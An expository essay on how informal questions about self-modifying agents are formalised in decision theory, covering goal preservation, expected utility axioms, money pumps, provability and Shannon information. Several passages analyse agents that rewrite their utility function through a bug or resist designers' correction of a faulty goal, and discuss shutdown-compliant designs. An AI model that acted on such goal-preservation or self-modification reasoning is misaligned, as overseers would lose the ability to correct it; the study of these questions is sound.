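# How Informal Questions about Self-Modifying Agents Are Made Precise in Formal Decision Theory

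## What it means to make a question about self-modifying agents precise

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anything that selects actions in pursuit of a goal, should choose when it is uncertain what its actions will lead to. In the standard problems, such as choosing a bet or a medical treatment, the choice does not change the agent's goals or how it reasons. A self-modifying agent can also take actions that change how it will choose later, by altering its code, goals or decision rule. The clearest example is a computer program that can write to its own source file. Since the late 2000s, a fairly small group of computer scientists, mathematicians and philosophers has tried to turn informal questions about such agents into definitions and theorems.

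One of those questions is whether an agent that could rewrite itself would choose to stay as it is. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an influential answer about goals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, the numerical scales on which they rank outcomes. The transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), summarizes his reasoning with an example. If a book-loving agent acquired the goal of burning books, it would spend its future working against everything it had cared about, so it has reason to protect its current goal.

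He allowed some odd exceptions. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own stored goal, such as maximising the time during which the utility function in its memory reads zero. It might be short of storage and delete parts of its goal that it never expects to use. Or it might add a desire for revenge and show the change to a rival as a deterrent. These cases make the general claim false as stated, and a reader can't tell from the ordinary wording where it stops being true.

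### Policy, utility and expected utility

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument. It starts from a standard model in which the agent takes an action, the environment returns a percept (whatever the agent observes), and the cycle repeats. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy gives the agent's action for every history it may face. A utility function assigns each history a number, with higher numbers for better histories. The agent's belief assigns probabilities to the next percept, given the history and the action.

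The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, suppose a chess program gets utility 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and currently wins 60% of its games. It can install a patch to its search routine. With probability 0.8, the patch works and raises the program's win rate to 70%. Otherwise, the patch breaks something and lowers the win rate to 10%.

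Keep the old code: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60
Install the patch: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58

The program stays as it is, but only by a small margin. If the patch had worked with probability 0.9, the second line would have come to 0.64 and the program would have changed itself. So the opening question, read literally, has no general answer even for one very simple agent. The literal reading also misses the worry behind the question, which is whether the program would still be trying to win at chess after the change, not whether it would have a better search routine.

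### What the question leaves open

The first step is to define what an agent is. If an agent is defined as its policy, two programs that act alike on every history count as the same agent, even if their code or speed differs. The definition also determines what counts as a change to the agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that a learning program that adjusts its behaviour with every game still follows a single policy, because a policy already takes the whole history into account. Learning from experience is therefore not self-modification in their model, although in ordinary speech such a program changes itself all the time.

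The model must also specify what the agent can change. In one version, each action consists of a move in the world and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. In the other, the second part is a new utility function. The first version uses names because actions cannot contain every possible policy. If they could, there would be at least as many actions as policies. But a policy is a function from histories to actions, and there are always more such functions than actions, for the same reason that a set has more subsets than members. Some policies therefore have no name and the agent cannot select them, so this model cannot describe an agent that can rewrite itself in any way whatever.

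The largest gap concerns how the agent compares results, and what it knows about itself when it does so. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Keep the figure of 60% wins for the unmodified agent, and suppose that after the replacement, with no reason left to play well, it would win 10%. Three ways of valuing the future now come apart:

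| How the agent values the future | Keep the goal | Replace it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have then ("hedonistic") | 0.6 | 1 | Replaces it |
| By its present utility function, ignoring the effect on its later moves ("ignorant") | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| By its present utility function, foreseeing the effect on its later moves ("realistic") | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keeps it |

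Everitt and colleagues proved a general theorem for each row. Omohundro's argument holds for the realistic agent and fails for the other two, although all three maximise expected utility in some recognisable sense. But the model lets even the realistic agent know exactly which of its actions modify it and how. A real program might be unsure what a patch does, or what its own code will do next week. Everitt and colleagues listed relaxing that assumption as a priority for further work.

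### From words to a theorem

Formal treatments of questions about self-modifying agents tend to follow the same steps, though papers may present them in different orders. The theorist chooses the objects, defines the property in question, states the assumptions, and proves or refutes the claim. The last step, which is easy to skip, is to ask which assumption was responsible for the result.

For the realistic agent, the objects are histories, policies and utility functions. The property is that any policy the agent switches to scores as well as the original one, by the original utility function, on the histories that actually occur. The agent may still change its code in harmless ways, such as switching to a faster version of the same program. The assumptions include that the agent starts with an optimal policy and that neither its utility nor its percepts depend on the record of past modifications.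 The proof proceeds one time step at a time. If the agent is choosing optimally now, it will not switch to a policy that would do worse, because choosing its original policy would score higher.

An earlier paper, Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), helps to show which assumption makes the realistic agent's rewrites harmless. Hibbard also proved that an agent would not modify its utility function, but his agent changes itself only for a strict gain in value. Under that rule, even the ignorant agent leaves itself alone, because it sees no difference between the options. Everitt and colleagues dropped the rule, let the agent break ties in any way, and found that the realistic agent's rewrites were still harmless. Their result therefore depends on the combination of foresight with present goals.

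### Explication as a yardstick

"Scores as well by the original utility function" may not be what anyone meant by staying as one is. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had a general account of replacing an informal concept with a formal one, which he called explication. In 1950 he described the task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*). The inexact concept is the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) divides the procedure into two phases. One clarifies the old concept informally, with examples of what does and does not fall under it. The other introduces the new concept by explicit rules, inside the theory where it will be used.

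Carnap judged the result by four criteria, all of them matters of degree. Similarity means that the new concept can replace the old one in the contexts that matter. Exactness means that its rules of use are clear. Fruitfulness means that it can be used in many general laws or theorems. Simplicity decides between candidates that do well on the other three. Similarity can be sacrificed for the other criteria. For example, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales, but biologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded them because it supported better generalisations.

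Because the old concept is inexact, no explicatum is uniquely correct, and a single word sometimes needs several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap describes how he distinguished two senses in which evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. In the first, the evidence makes the hypothesis probable beyond some threshold; in the second, it merely raises the probability. Evidence that lifts a hypothesis from 1% to 10% confirms it in the second sense but, on any ordinary threshold, not in the first. A well-known argument that every statement confirms every other relied on premises that suit different senses. "An agent will preserve its goals" is similarly ambiguous among the three ways of valuing the future.

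Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that to replace a concept in this way is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise from imprecise language, so little is lost if the original problem disappears under a better formulation. This seems right for some puzzles but less so for the fear that a machine might drop the goal its makers gave it, which does not come from imprecise language and does not go away when someone defines a policy. By Carnap's criteria, the theorem about realistic agents does well on exactness and fruitfulness. It separates cases that the informal argument treated as one, and it has the awkward consequence that a realistic agent will resist its designers when they try to correct a badly specified goal. The theorem is weak on similarity because its agent, unlike any program, finds optimal policies without using time or computation and is certain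 about the effects of its own modifications.

### Proofs as objects

An agent with doubts about a rewrite needs a standard for being sure, and the strictest one available is proof. A formal theory consists of a language with a fixed grammar, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Checking a proof takes no insight, which matters for agents. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) explains that an algorithm can decide whether a given string is a correct proof of a given sentence.

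Sentences and proofs are strings of symbols, and one can number the strings, so that a statement about proofs becomes a statement about numbers. Arithmetic can then express the claim "some number encodes a proof of φ", where φ is any sentence of arithmetic. Logicians call the formula that does this the provability predicate and write the claim as □φ, "φ is provable". Even when φ is about prime numbers, □φ is about what the theory can derive. If the theory is sound, every sentence it proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, the theory can prove "if □φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ. This restriction causes much of the trouble agents have in trusting their successors.

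### Programs that refer to their own code

A program can reason about all of its own code without having to contain a copy of itself, a copy of that copy, and so on, as a quine shows. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own source text. The trick is to use one piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as quoted material. An English version is: print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out the whole of it, including the quotation. Fenner mentions a quine in C that is 80 characters long.

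The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general fact in 1938, in two lines of a short note. In words, whatever computation one wants to perform on a program's text together with some input, there is a program that performs it on its own text. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, gives it as a formula:

{z}(x) = f(z, x)

Here f is any computable function of two arguments, z is the number that encodes a program, and {z}(x) is that program's output on input x. The theorem therefore lets a programmer include the line "obtain my own source code" in a program. The function f might, for example, compare the estimated performance of the code z with that of a proposed replacement x and print whichever looks better.

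Fenner's proof shows how a program gets a copy of its own text. The task, A, takes a program text and an input. A program F takes any program M and prints a new program, which first runs M on M's own text to get some text r, then carries out A on r and the input. When F is given its own text, it prints a program R whose first step is to run F on F's text. That step outputs the text of R, so R then carries out A on its own text and the input. R computes this copy when it starts, so the copy doesn't have to be stored inside it. The same method yields two programs that each have access to the other's text as well as their own, which is useful when an agent and its environment are both programs.

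An agent with a full copy of its own source code and a sound formal theory, one that proves only true statements, can still be unable to prove a simple fact about its own behaviour. Fenner gives the example of a program that goes through all strings in turn, looking for a proof in some fixed formal theory that the program itself never halts. If it finds one, it halts. If the theory is sound, no such proof exists, since finding it would make the program halt and the proved sentence false. So the program searches for ever, and the sentence "this program never halts" is true but unprovable in the theory. This is a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931.

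### Where the research programme came from

Omohundro presented his argument informally, in words, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008. Much of the later work to state such arguments mathematically came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, which set out a programme in 2014. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted a formal account of the problem a highly capable system is supposed to solve, and they held that "maximise expected utility" does not provide one. It does not specify which possible worlds the agent should consider or how to identify its available actions. It also does not define what "would happen" if a deterministic agent took an action that it is not going to take.

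Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible continuations. Building the whole tree isn't feasible, but the description made clear what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein hoped for a comparable description of agents in general, and whether that requires new mathematics has been disputed since. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's page for the agenda lists six supporting papers, including one on reliable reasoning for self-modifying agents.

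*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) later reorganised much of this material around a contrast between two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, acts on it only through a controller, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and she is smaller than it and made of the same stuff. Everitt and colleagues used a model built for agents like Alexei, so they had to add self-modification by attaching the name of a new policy to every action. A model of Emmy needs no such addition, since any action that rearranges the matter around her might also rearrange her.

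## The first precedent: how preference became measurable utility

Everitt and colleagues gave each of their agents a utility function at the outset. Early in the twentieth century, many economists doubted that the numbers in such a function meant anything. People prefer some things to others, but it isn't obvious what observation would show that someone wants tea twice as much as coffee. Mathematicians, economists and statisticians worked out an answer between 1926 and 1954. People later used it to argue that a self-modifying agent would turn itself into a maximiser of expected utility.

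### The ordinalists' doubt

The economist Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that choices are the only secure evidence about utility, and that choices reveal only an order. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8.

The difference matters when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the same person can either have coffee or toss a coin to decide between tea and milk. On the first set of numbers, both options have an expected utility of 2. On the second, coffee has 0 and the coin toss has 46. If only the order of the numbers is meaningful, then which option maximises expected utility depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

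Rescuing the advice requires only that utility have an interval scale, as temperature does in Celsius and Fahrenheit. These scales differ in both their zero and their unit, so it means nothing to say that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C (in Fahrenheit, the figures are 68 and 50). But the step from 10°C to 30°C is twice the step from 10°C to 20°C on either scale. Changing the zero and unit of an interval scale for utility turns every utility u into au + b, where a is positive. Every expected utility changes in the same way, so the options stay in the same order. The ordinalists' opponents therefore had to show only that, once tea is assigned a utility of 1 and milk 0, something about the person determines where coffee falls between them.

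### Ramsey's method

The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey found a way to do this in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". His main aim was to measure belief, which is difficult to do from bets because they depend on desires as well. Someone who refuses a bet on rain may doubt that it will rain or may not want the prize. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs how Ramsey separated belief from desire.

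Ramsey started with a proposition P that a person doesn't care about in itself, such as "there is a dust storm on Mars". One deal gives her sunshine if P is true and snow if it is false, and another deal swaps the two. If she prefers sunshine to snow but is indifferent between the deals, she must think P exactly as likely as not. Otherwise she would choose the deal that gives her sunshine in the more likely case. P can now serve as a fair coin. If sunshine has a utility of 1 and snow has 0, an outcome that she values exactly as much as the first deal has 0.5. An outcome that she values exactly as much as a deal on P between that one and sunshine has 0.75, and so on.

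The last step recovers her beliefs about propositions she does care about. Suppose she is indifferent between getting z for certain and a deal that gives her x if Q is true and y if it is false. Then her degree of belief in Q is:

(u(z) − u(y)) / (u(x) − u(y))

If x is worth 1, y is worth 0 and z is worth 0.25, she believes Q to degree 0.25.

Ramsey's method assumes that the agent ranks deals by their expected utility. Bradley argues that this assumption is legitimate because Ramsey was asking how to measure belief and desire given a theory of action, not trying to justify the theory. Ramsey considered the theory only a useful approximation. He left the details of his proof unfinished and compared completing them to "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

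### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler method in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and added a proof to the 1947 edition. They used lotteries with known probabilities in place of Ramsey's neutral propositions. They also worked out the conditions an agent's preferences must meet for the method to work.

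Write X ≻ Y for "the agent prefers X to Y", X ~ Y for indifference, and X ≿ Y for "X is at least as preferred as Y". The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. In the form now standard, there are four axioms, which apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X (or both).
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.
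- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them, in the sense that X ≿ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that any other function that represents the preferences in this sense has the form au + b with a > 0. Utility is therefore measured on an interval scale, as the reply to the ordinalists required.

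For example, let A be the best outcome, C the worst, and B something in between. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C.

u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

If A were 100 and C were 20, B would be 76, which is still seven tenths of the way from C to A. The number also predicts choices the agent has not yet faced. Suppose the agent can have either a 50% chance of B or a 40% chance of A, getting C otherwise. With A at 1 and C at 0, the expected utilities are 0.35 and 0.40, so it should take the chance of A.

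Independence justifies this calculation. Since the agent is indifferent between B and the 70:30 lottery, independence (together with the other axioms) lets us substitute that lottery for B wherever B occurs. A 50% chance of B then becomes a 35% chance of A (50% of 70%). The agent is now comparing a 35% chance of A with a 40% chance, and independence also guarantees that it prefers the larger chance of the better outcome.

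The general proof works the same way. For every outcome o, continuity guarantees a probability u(o) such that the agent is indifferent between o and a lottery that gives A with probability u(o) and C otherwise. Replacing each outcome in a complicated lottery with its matching lottery gives a single lottery over A and C. The probability of A in this lottery is p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …, which is the expected utility. The sum is linear in the probabilities because each substitution is valid whatever else the lottery contains. An agent that gave extra weight to the worst possible outcome, or disliked a wide spread of outcomes, would not accept the substitutions.

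In Carnap's terms, the new concept is more exact than the old one but somewhat less similar to it than it could be. The 0.7 measures how the agent trades B against risks, which may not match how strongly it feels about B. We also can't conclude that Ann wants B more than Bob does, because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. Even the link to choice is looser than the ordinalists would have liked. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone offered a lottery between peace in Syria and the ability to play the piano. The offer would change her beliefs about the world, so her choice may not reveal how she ranked the options before.

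### Savage's extension and the Allais choices

Agents seldom know the odds they face. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage therefore took no probabilities as given. His agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. From axioms on that ranking, Savage derived both a unique probability function and a utility function. His counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle, under which states where two acts have the same outcome should not affect which act the agent prefers. The derivation requires strong background assumptions. For example, the agent must have preferences about imaginary acts that produce the same outcome in every state, even if that outcome would make no sense in some states. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concludes that nobody could seriously regard all of Savage's axioms as requirements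 of rationality.

The best-known challenge to independence came from the French economist Maurice Allais in 1953. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes in millions of dollars:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1b | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 2a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2b | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose 1a over 1b, because 1a guarantees a million, and then choose 2b over 2a. But tickets 12–100 pay the same in 1a as in 1b, and the same in 2a as in 2b. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. No utility function fits both preferences, because with u(0) = 0, the first requires 0.11u(1) to be greater than 0.10u(5), and the second requires it to be smaller.

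Savage made these choices himself when he first saw the problem. After laying it out as a table of tickets, he decided he had made a mistake and changed one of his choices. Others defend the choices by arguing that the table misdescribes the outcomes, since winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just winning nothing. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, notes that if one may redescribe outcomes without limit, every sequence of choices is compatible with the axioms. He proposes counting two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. For the Allais choices, the dispute then becomes whether it is rational to care about regret.

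### Preferences with gaps

An agent with no preference between X and Y may be indifferent between them, or it may have what Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, calls a preferential gap. Completeness rules out such gaps. Thornley separates the two cases by adding a small bonus to one option. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Completeness looks harmless because an agent that has to choose will choose something, but the game theorist Robert Aumann was already questioning it in 1962.

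An agent with incomplete preferences can be represented by several utility functions, so that it prefers X to Y when all of them give X the higher expected utility. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that such an agent can prefer a lottery to a sure option without preferring any of the lottery's prizes to that option. Suppose an apple is worth 1 and an orange 3 on one of the agent's utility functions, and the values are reversed on the other. A basket with one of each is worth 4 on both functions, and so is a coin toss between two apples and two oranges. If we add a little money to both prizes, the agent must prefer the toss to the basket. Yet it prefers neither prize to the basket, because each is worth more than the basket on one function and less on the other. The paper proves that, over a rich enough range of options, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy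 both independence and the principle that a better lottery must have at least one better prize.

However, gaps need not make rational choice impossible. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) find in *Small amendment arguments* that arguments from small improvements, like the extra dollar, need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

### From the axioms to an agent that rewrites itself

The theorem is about agents whose preferences already satisfy the axioms. It gives no reason to expect that an artificial agent's preferences will. Omohundro tried to supply one in a 2007 paper on self-improving systems, where he set out to derive expected utility from the avoidance of "vulnerabilities". With its steps separated, the argument runs:

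1. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms, there are situations in which it will make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will notice this and want to prevent it.
3. An agent that can modify itself can prevent it by changing its preferences to satisfy the axioms.
4. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the agent will then maximise the expectation of some utility function.

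The usual argument for the first premise is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the agent starts with A, a trader can give it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and charge a small fee each time. The agent then has A again but has lost three fees.

An agent that knows the whole series of offers in advance can escape by reasoning backwards from the last one, which leads it to take C and stop. Gustafsson therefore designed a pump that works on an agent with foresight. The agent holds A, and the trader first asks for a small payment to go away. If it refuses, he will offer B, and if it refuses that, he will offer C. The agent knows that it would accept C at the last step, so at the second step it would take B, which it prefers to C. At the first step it is therefore choosing between B and A minus the fee. It prefers A minus the fee, so it pays, although it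 could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson makes a strong case that cyclic preferences are irrational, but he assumes that preferences are irrational if they would lead to a sure loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Irrationality in this sense is not enough to support the second premise, because an agent that never expects to meet such a trader has little reason to use resources on rewriting itself.

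### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley challenged the first premise. Writers on AI safety had often supported it by citing "coherence theorems", which were supposed to show that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. (A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.) Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found none that shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not mention exploitation. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

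One commenter replied with a small theorem. If an agent has a price for moving between any two possible worlds, and no series of moves returns it to its starting world with less money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. The commenter acknowledged that his set-up assumed completeness, since the agent has a price for every pair of worlds. In the end they agreed on the mathematics and differed mainly over whether earlier writers had made an error or had just left an assumption unstated.

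A trader might be able to exploit preferential gaps. Suppose the agent holds the egg and a dollar, and has no preference between that and the album, or between the album and the egg alone. It might swap the egg and dollar for the album, then the album for the egg, and lose a dollar for nothing. But its preferences don't require it to make the second swap. Thornley suggests that the agent can prevent the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. If the agent knows which trades are coming, reasons backwards and has transitive strict preferences, this policy never requires it to act against a preference.

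In Gustafsson's more elaborate pump, which would force a loss, the agent starts with the egg and two dollars. The trader offers, in order, to leave it with the egg and one dollar, the egg alone, the album and one dollar, or the album alone, and stops once the agent accepts. At the last step the agent might accept the album alone, since it doesn't prefer to keep what it has. At the third step it therefore takes the album and a dollar, because refusing could leave it with the album alone, which is worse, and could not leave it with anything it prefers. At the second step, then, it is choosing between the egg alone and the album with a dollar, and it might take either. So at the first step it gives up a dollar to avoid the risk of losing two.

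Thornley's policy also defeats this pump. An agent that has turned down the album and a dollar will not later accept the album alone, so it can safely refuse every offer. Gustafsson rules the policy out with a principle he calls decision-tree separability, under which a rational agent should consider only the options still open and ignore those it turned down earlier. This is a respectable, although contested, view about rationality, but it seems much weaker as a prediction about machines, because an artificial agent can keep a list of what it has refused and consult it.

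### Would an agent fill in its own gaps?

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell tried to rescue the argument through self-modification. They imagine two people who share a pizza and can each veto any trade. One ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. The other ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. They therefore refuse to trade mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni.

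Before any offers arrive, the two can sign a contract. The first person gives up the veto on moves from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and the second gives up the veto on moves from anchovy to pepperoni with some other probability. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Overall, they then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both want. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with gaps of this kind has a reason to rewrite its preferences until the gaps are gone. They also list weak points in the argument, including that the two people plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and that both are assumed to expect the same offers.

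The gain also depends on comparing the contract with a poor choice rule, which refuses every exchange that isn't a definite improvement. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) replaces that rule. His agent considers whole plans, discards any that is worse than another available plan, and breaks ties against plans that were worse than some alternative earlier on. He proved that this agent avoids both the losses its preferences would force on it and those they would merely permit, even under uncertainty. The agent can therefore fix its vulnerability by changing how it chooses, without changing its preferences, so the third step of Omohundro's argument fails.

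Critics asked whether an agent that always takes the album over the bare egg after a certain point has in effect acquired a preference. Petersen answers with a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water. The prediction therefore reflects the plan it happened to pick rather than a preference. His answer is less complete for agents that meet options they had never considered. They may come to act as if some gaps in their preferences had closed, but he proved a permanent limit on how far this can go.

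Petersen's results matter beyond the theory of choice because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to build agents that don't resist shutdown. If capable agents inevitably closed their gaps, that proposal would fail. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees with Thornley and Petersen on the theory, and adds that exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so an agent with limited resources may do better without attempting it. A later forum post, *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, suggests that an economy may be a stable optimiser that violates independence. Someone who fears an event can spend money preparing for it, which leaves them with less influence if the event never happens. Adding a chance of the event therefore changes the economy's overall preferences in the case where it doesn't occur. The post calls this only a possible example, because its author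 knows of no mathematical account of how an economy could protect itself from invaders or thieves.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving up continuity. Its agent gives a shutdown instruction absolute priority over its other tasks and compares options on task performance only when they are equal on obedience. Let A be obeying and doing the task very well, B obeying and doing it passably, and C evading shutdown. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, but it prefers B to any lottery between A and C, even if the chance of C is one in a billion. B therefore can't be represented by a number like 0.7. Such an agent would sacrifice any amount of useful work to remove the slightest risk of disobedience. The threat of exploitation by traders would give it little reason to change, though, since continuity is the one axiom for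 which Gustafsson could construct only "almost a money-pump argument".

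## The second precedent: how information and computation were defined

Much of the argument about utility theory is over whether its axioms are reasonable. Claude Shannon also gave axioms for a vague word, "information", in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). But he used theorems rather than the axioms to justify the quantity he defined, by showing what he could prove with it about telegraph and telephone lines.

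### Information without meaning

An engineer who designs a telegraph doesn't know which messages people will send. The system has to work for all of them, whatever they mean, so Shannon called meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The sender's selection of each message from a set of possible ones is what matters. If there are n equally likely messages, a natural measure of the information in one of them is the logarithm of n, which is in bits when the base is 2. A switch with two positions stores one bit. Three switches have eight joint positions and store three bits, which fits the intuition that they should hold three times as much as one.

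Messages are rarely equally likely, however. Shannon therefore looked for a function H of the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ that would measure how uncertain we are about which message will come. He set three conditions:

- H changes continuously with the probabilities.
- If all n possibilities are equally likely, H increases with n.
- If someone splits a choice into two successive choices, H for the whole is the sum of H for the parts, each weighted by how often that part occurs.

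Suppose there are three possibilities with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. We can first toss a fair coin to decide between the first possibility and the other two. If it comes down for the other two, we choose between them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The second choice occurs only half the time, so the third condition requires:

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + 1/2 × H(2/3, 1/3)

Shannon proved that the only functions to satisfy all three conditions have the form:

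H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

K is a positive constant that sets the unit. With K = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the right-hand side of the example is 1 + 1/2 × 0.918, and both sides equal about 1.46 bits.

The logarithm comes from the third condition. A choice among eight equally likely options is the same as three successive choices between two, so its H must be three times as large. More generally, H for sᵐ equal options must be m times H for s, and the only increasing functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. We can then get unequal probabilities by grouping equal ones. Imagine someone who throws a die and tells us first whether the result is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} or {6}, and then which number it is. The groups have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so:

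log 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + 1/2 × log 3 + 1/3 × log 2

The unknown term is 2.585 − 0.792 − 0.333, which is again 1.46. Continuity extends the result to probabilities that aren't fractions.

Shannon named H "entropy", after a quantity in physics with the same formula. H differs a good deal from information in the everyday sense. Because H is greatest when all possibilities are equally likely, a string of random letters carries more information than an English sentence of the same length. Shannon estimated that the structure of English determines about half of what we write. A machine that prints the digits of π has an entropy of zero, since the receiver could build a second machine and compute the same digits. Shannon admitted that this might be impractical and that one could then treat the digits as random. His definition therefore leaves out both meaning and how much work a computation takes,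 so it poorly suits an agent that is unsure what its own calculations will yield.

### What justified the measure

Like the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Shannon's conditions lead to a numerical scale with an arbitrary unit. But he wrote that the proof was "in no way necessary for the present theory" and served mainly to make his definitions plausible. He expected the definitions' real justification to "reside in their implications".

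One implication concerns compression. Suppose a source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. The obvious code uses two binary digits for every letter. Shannon's code uses 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. No code word is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each letter ends. The average length is:

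1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75

Shannon proved that no code can average fewer binary digits per symbol in the long run than the entropy of the source, and that for any source some code comes as close to the entropy as one likes. So the function he had derived from three conditions on uncertainty also gives the number of binary digits per symbol that an engineer needs.

The other main implication concerns noise. Suppose a line carries 1,000 random binary digits per second and one in a hundred arrives wrong. It is tempting to say that the line transmits 990 bits per second. But then a line so noisy that digits arrive correctly only by chance would transmit 500, although the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin. Counting errors ignores the fact that the receiver doesn't know where they are. Shannon instead subtracted the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what the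 sender had sent:

1,000 − 1,000 × H(0.99, 0.01) = 1,000 − 81 = 919 bits per second

The capacity of the channel is the highest value this difference can take over all possible sources. Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, some code makes errors as rare as one likes, and that above capacity no code does. This is surprising because one would expect ever rarer errors to require ever more repetition, until the rate of transmission fell to zero.

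Shannon's proof averages the error rate over a large group of codes and shows that the average is small, so at least one code in the group must have a small error rate. The proof does not produce that code, and usable codes came later. Varshney (2004), in *Engineering Theory and Mathematics in the Early Development of Information Theory*, credits Shannon's theory with paving the way for compact discs, modems and cellular phones.

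By the mid-1950s, researchers were applying information theory to biology, psychology, linguistics and economics. Shannon (1956), in *The Bandwagon*, warned them that its results had a very specific aim, and that applying them elsewhere took more than "translating words to a new domain". Whether people sometimes behave like ideal decoders, for example, is an experimental question that researchers must test in many situations. The coding theorems justify entropy as a measure of what it takes to send messages, but not as a measure of what a reader learns or how much a memory matters. A formal definition of "keeping one's goals" or "trusting a successor" likewise has to be justified for its intended use, and plausible axioms alone will not justify it.

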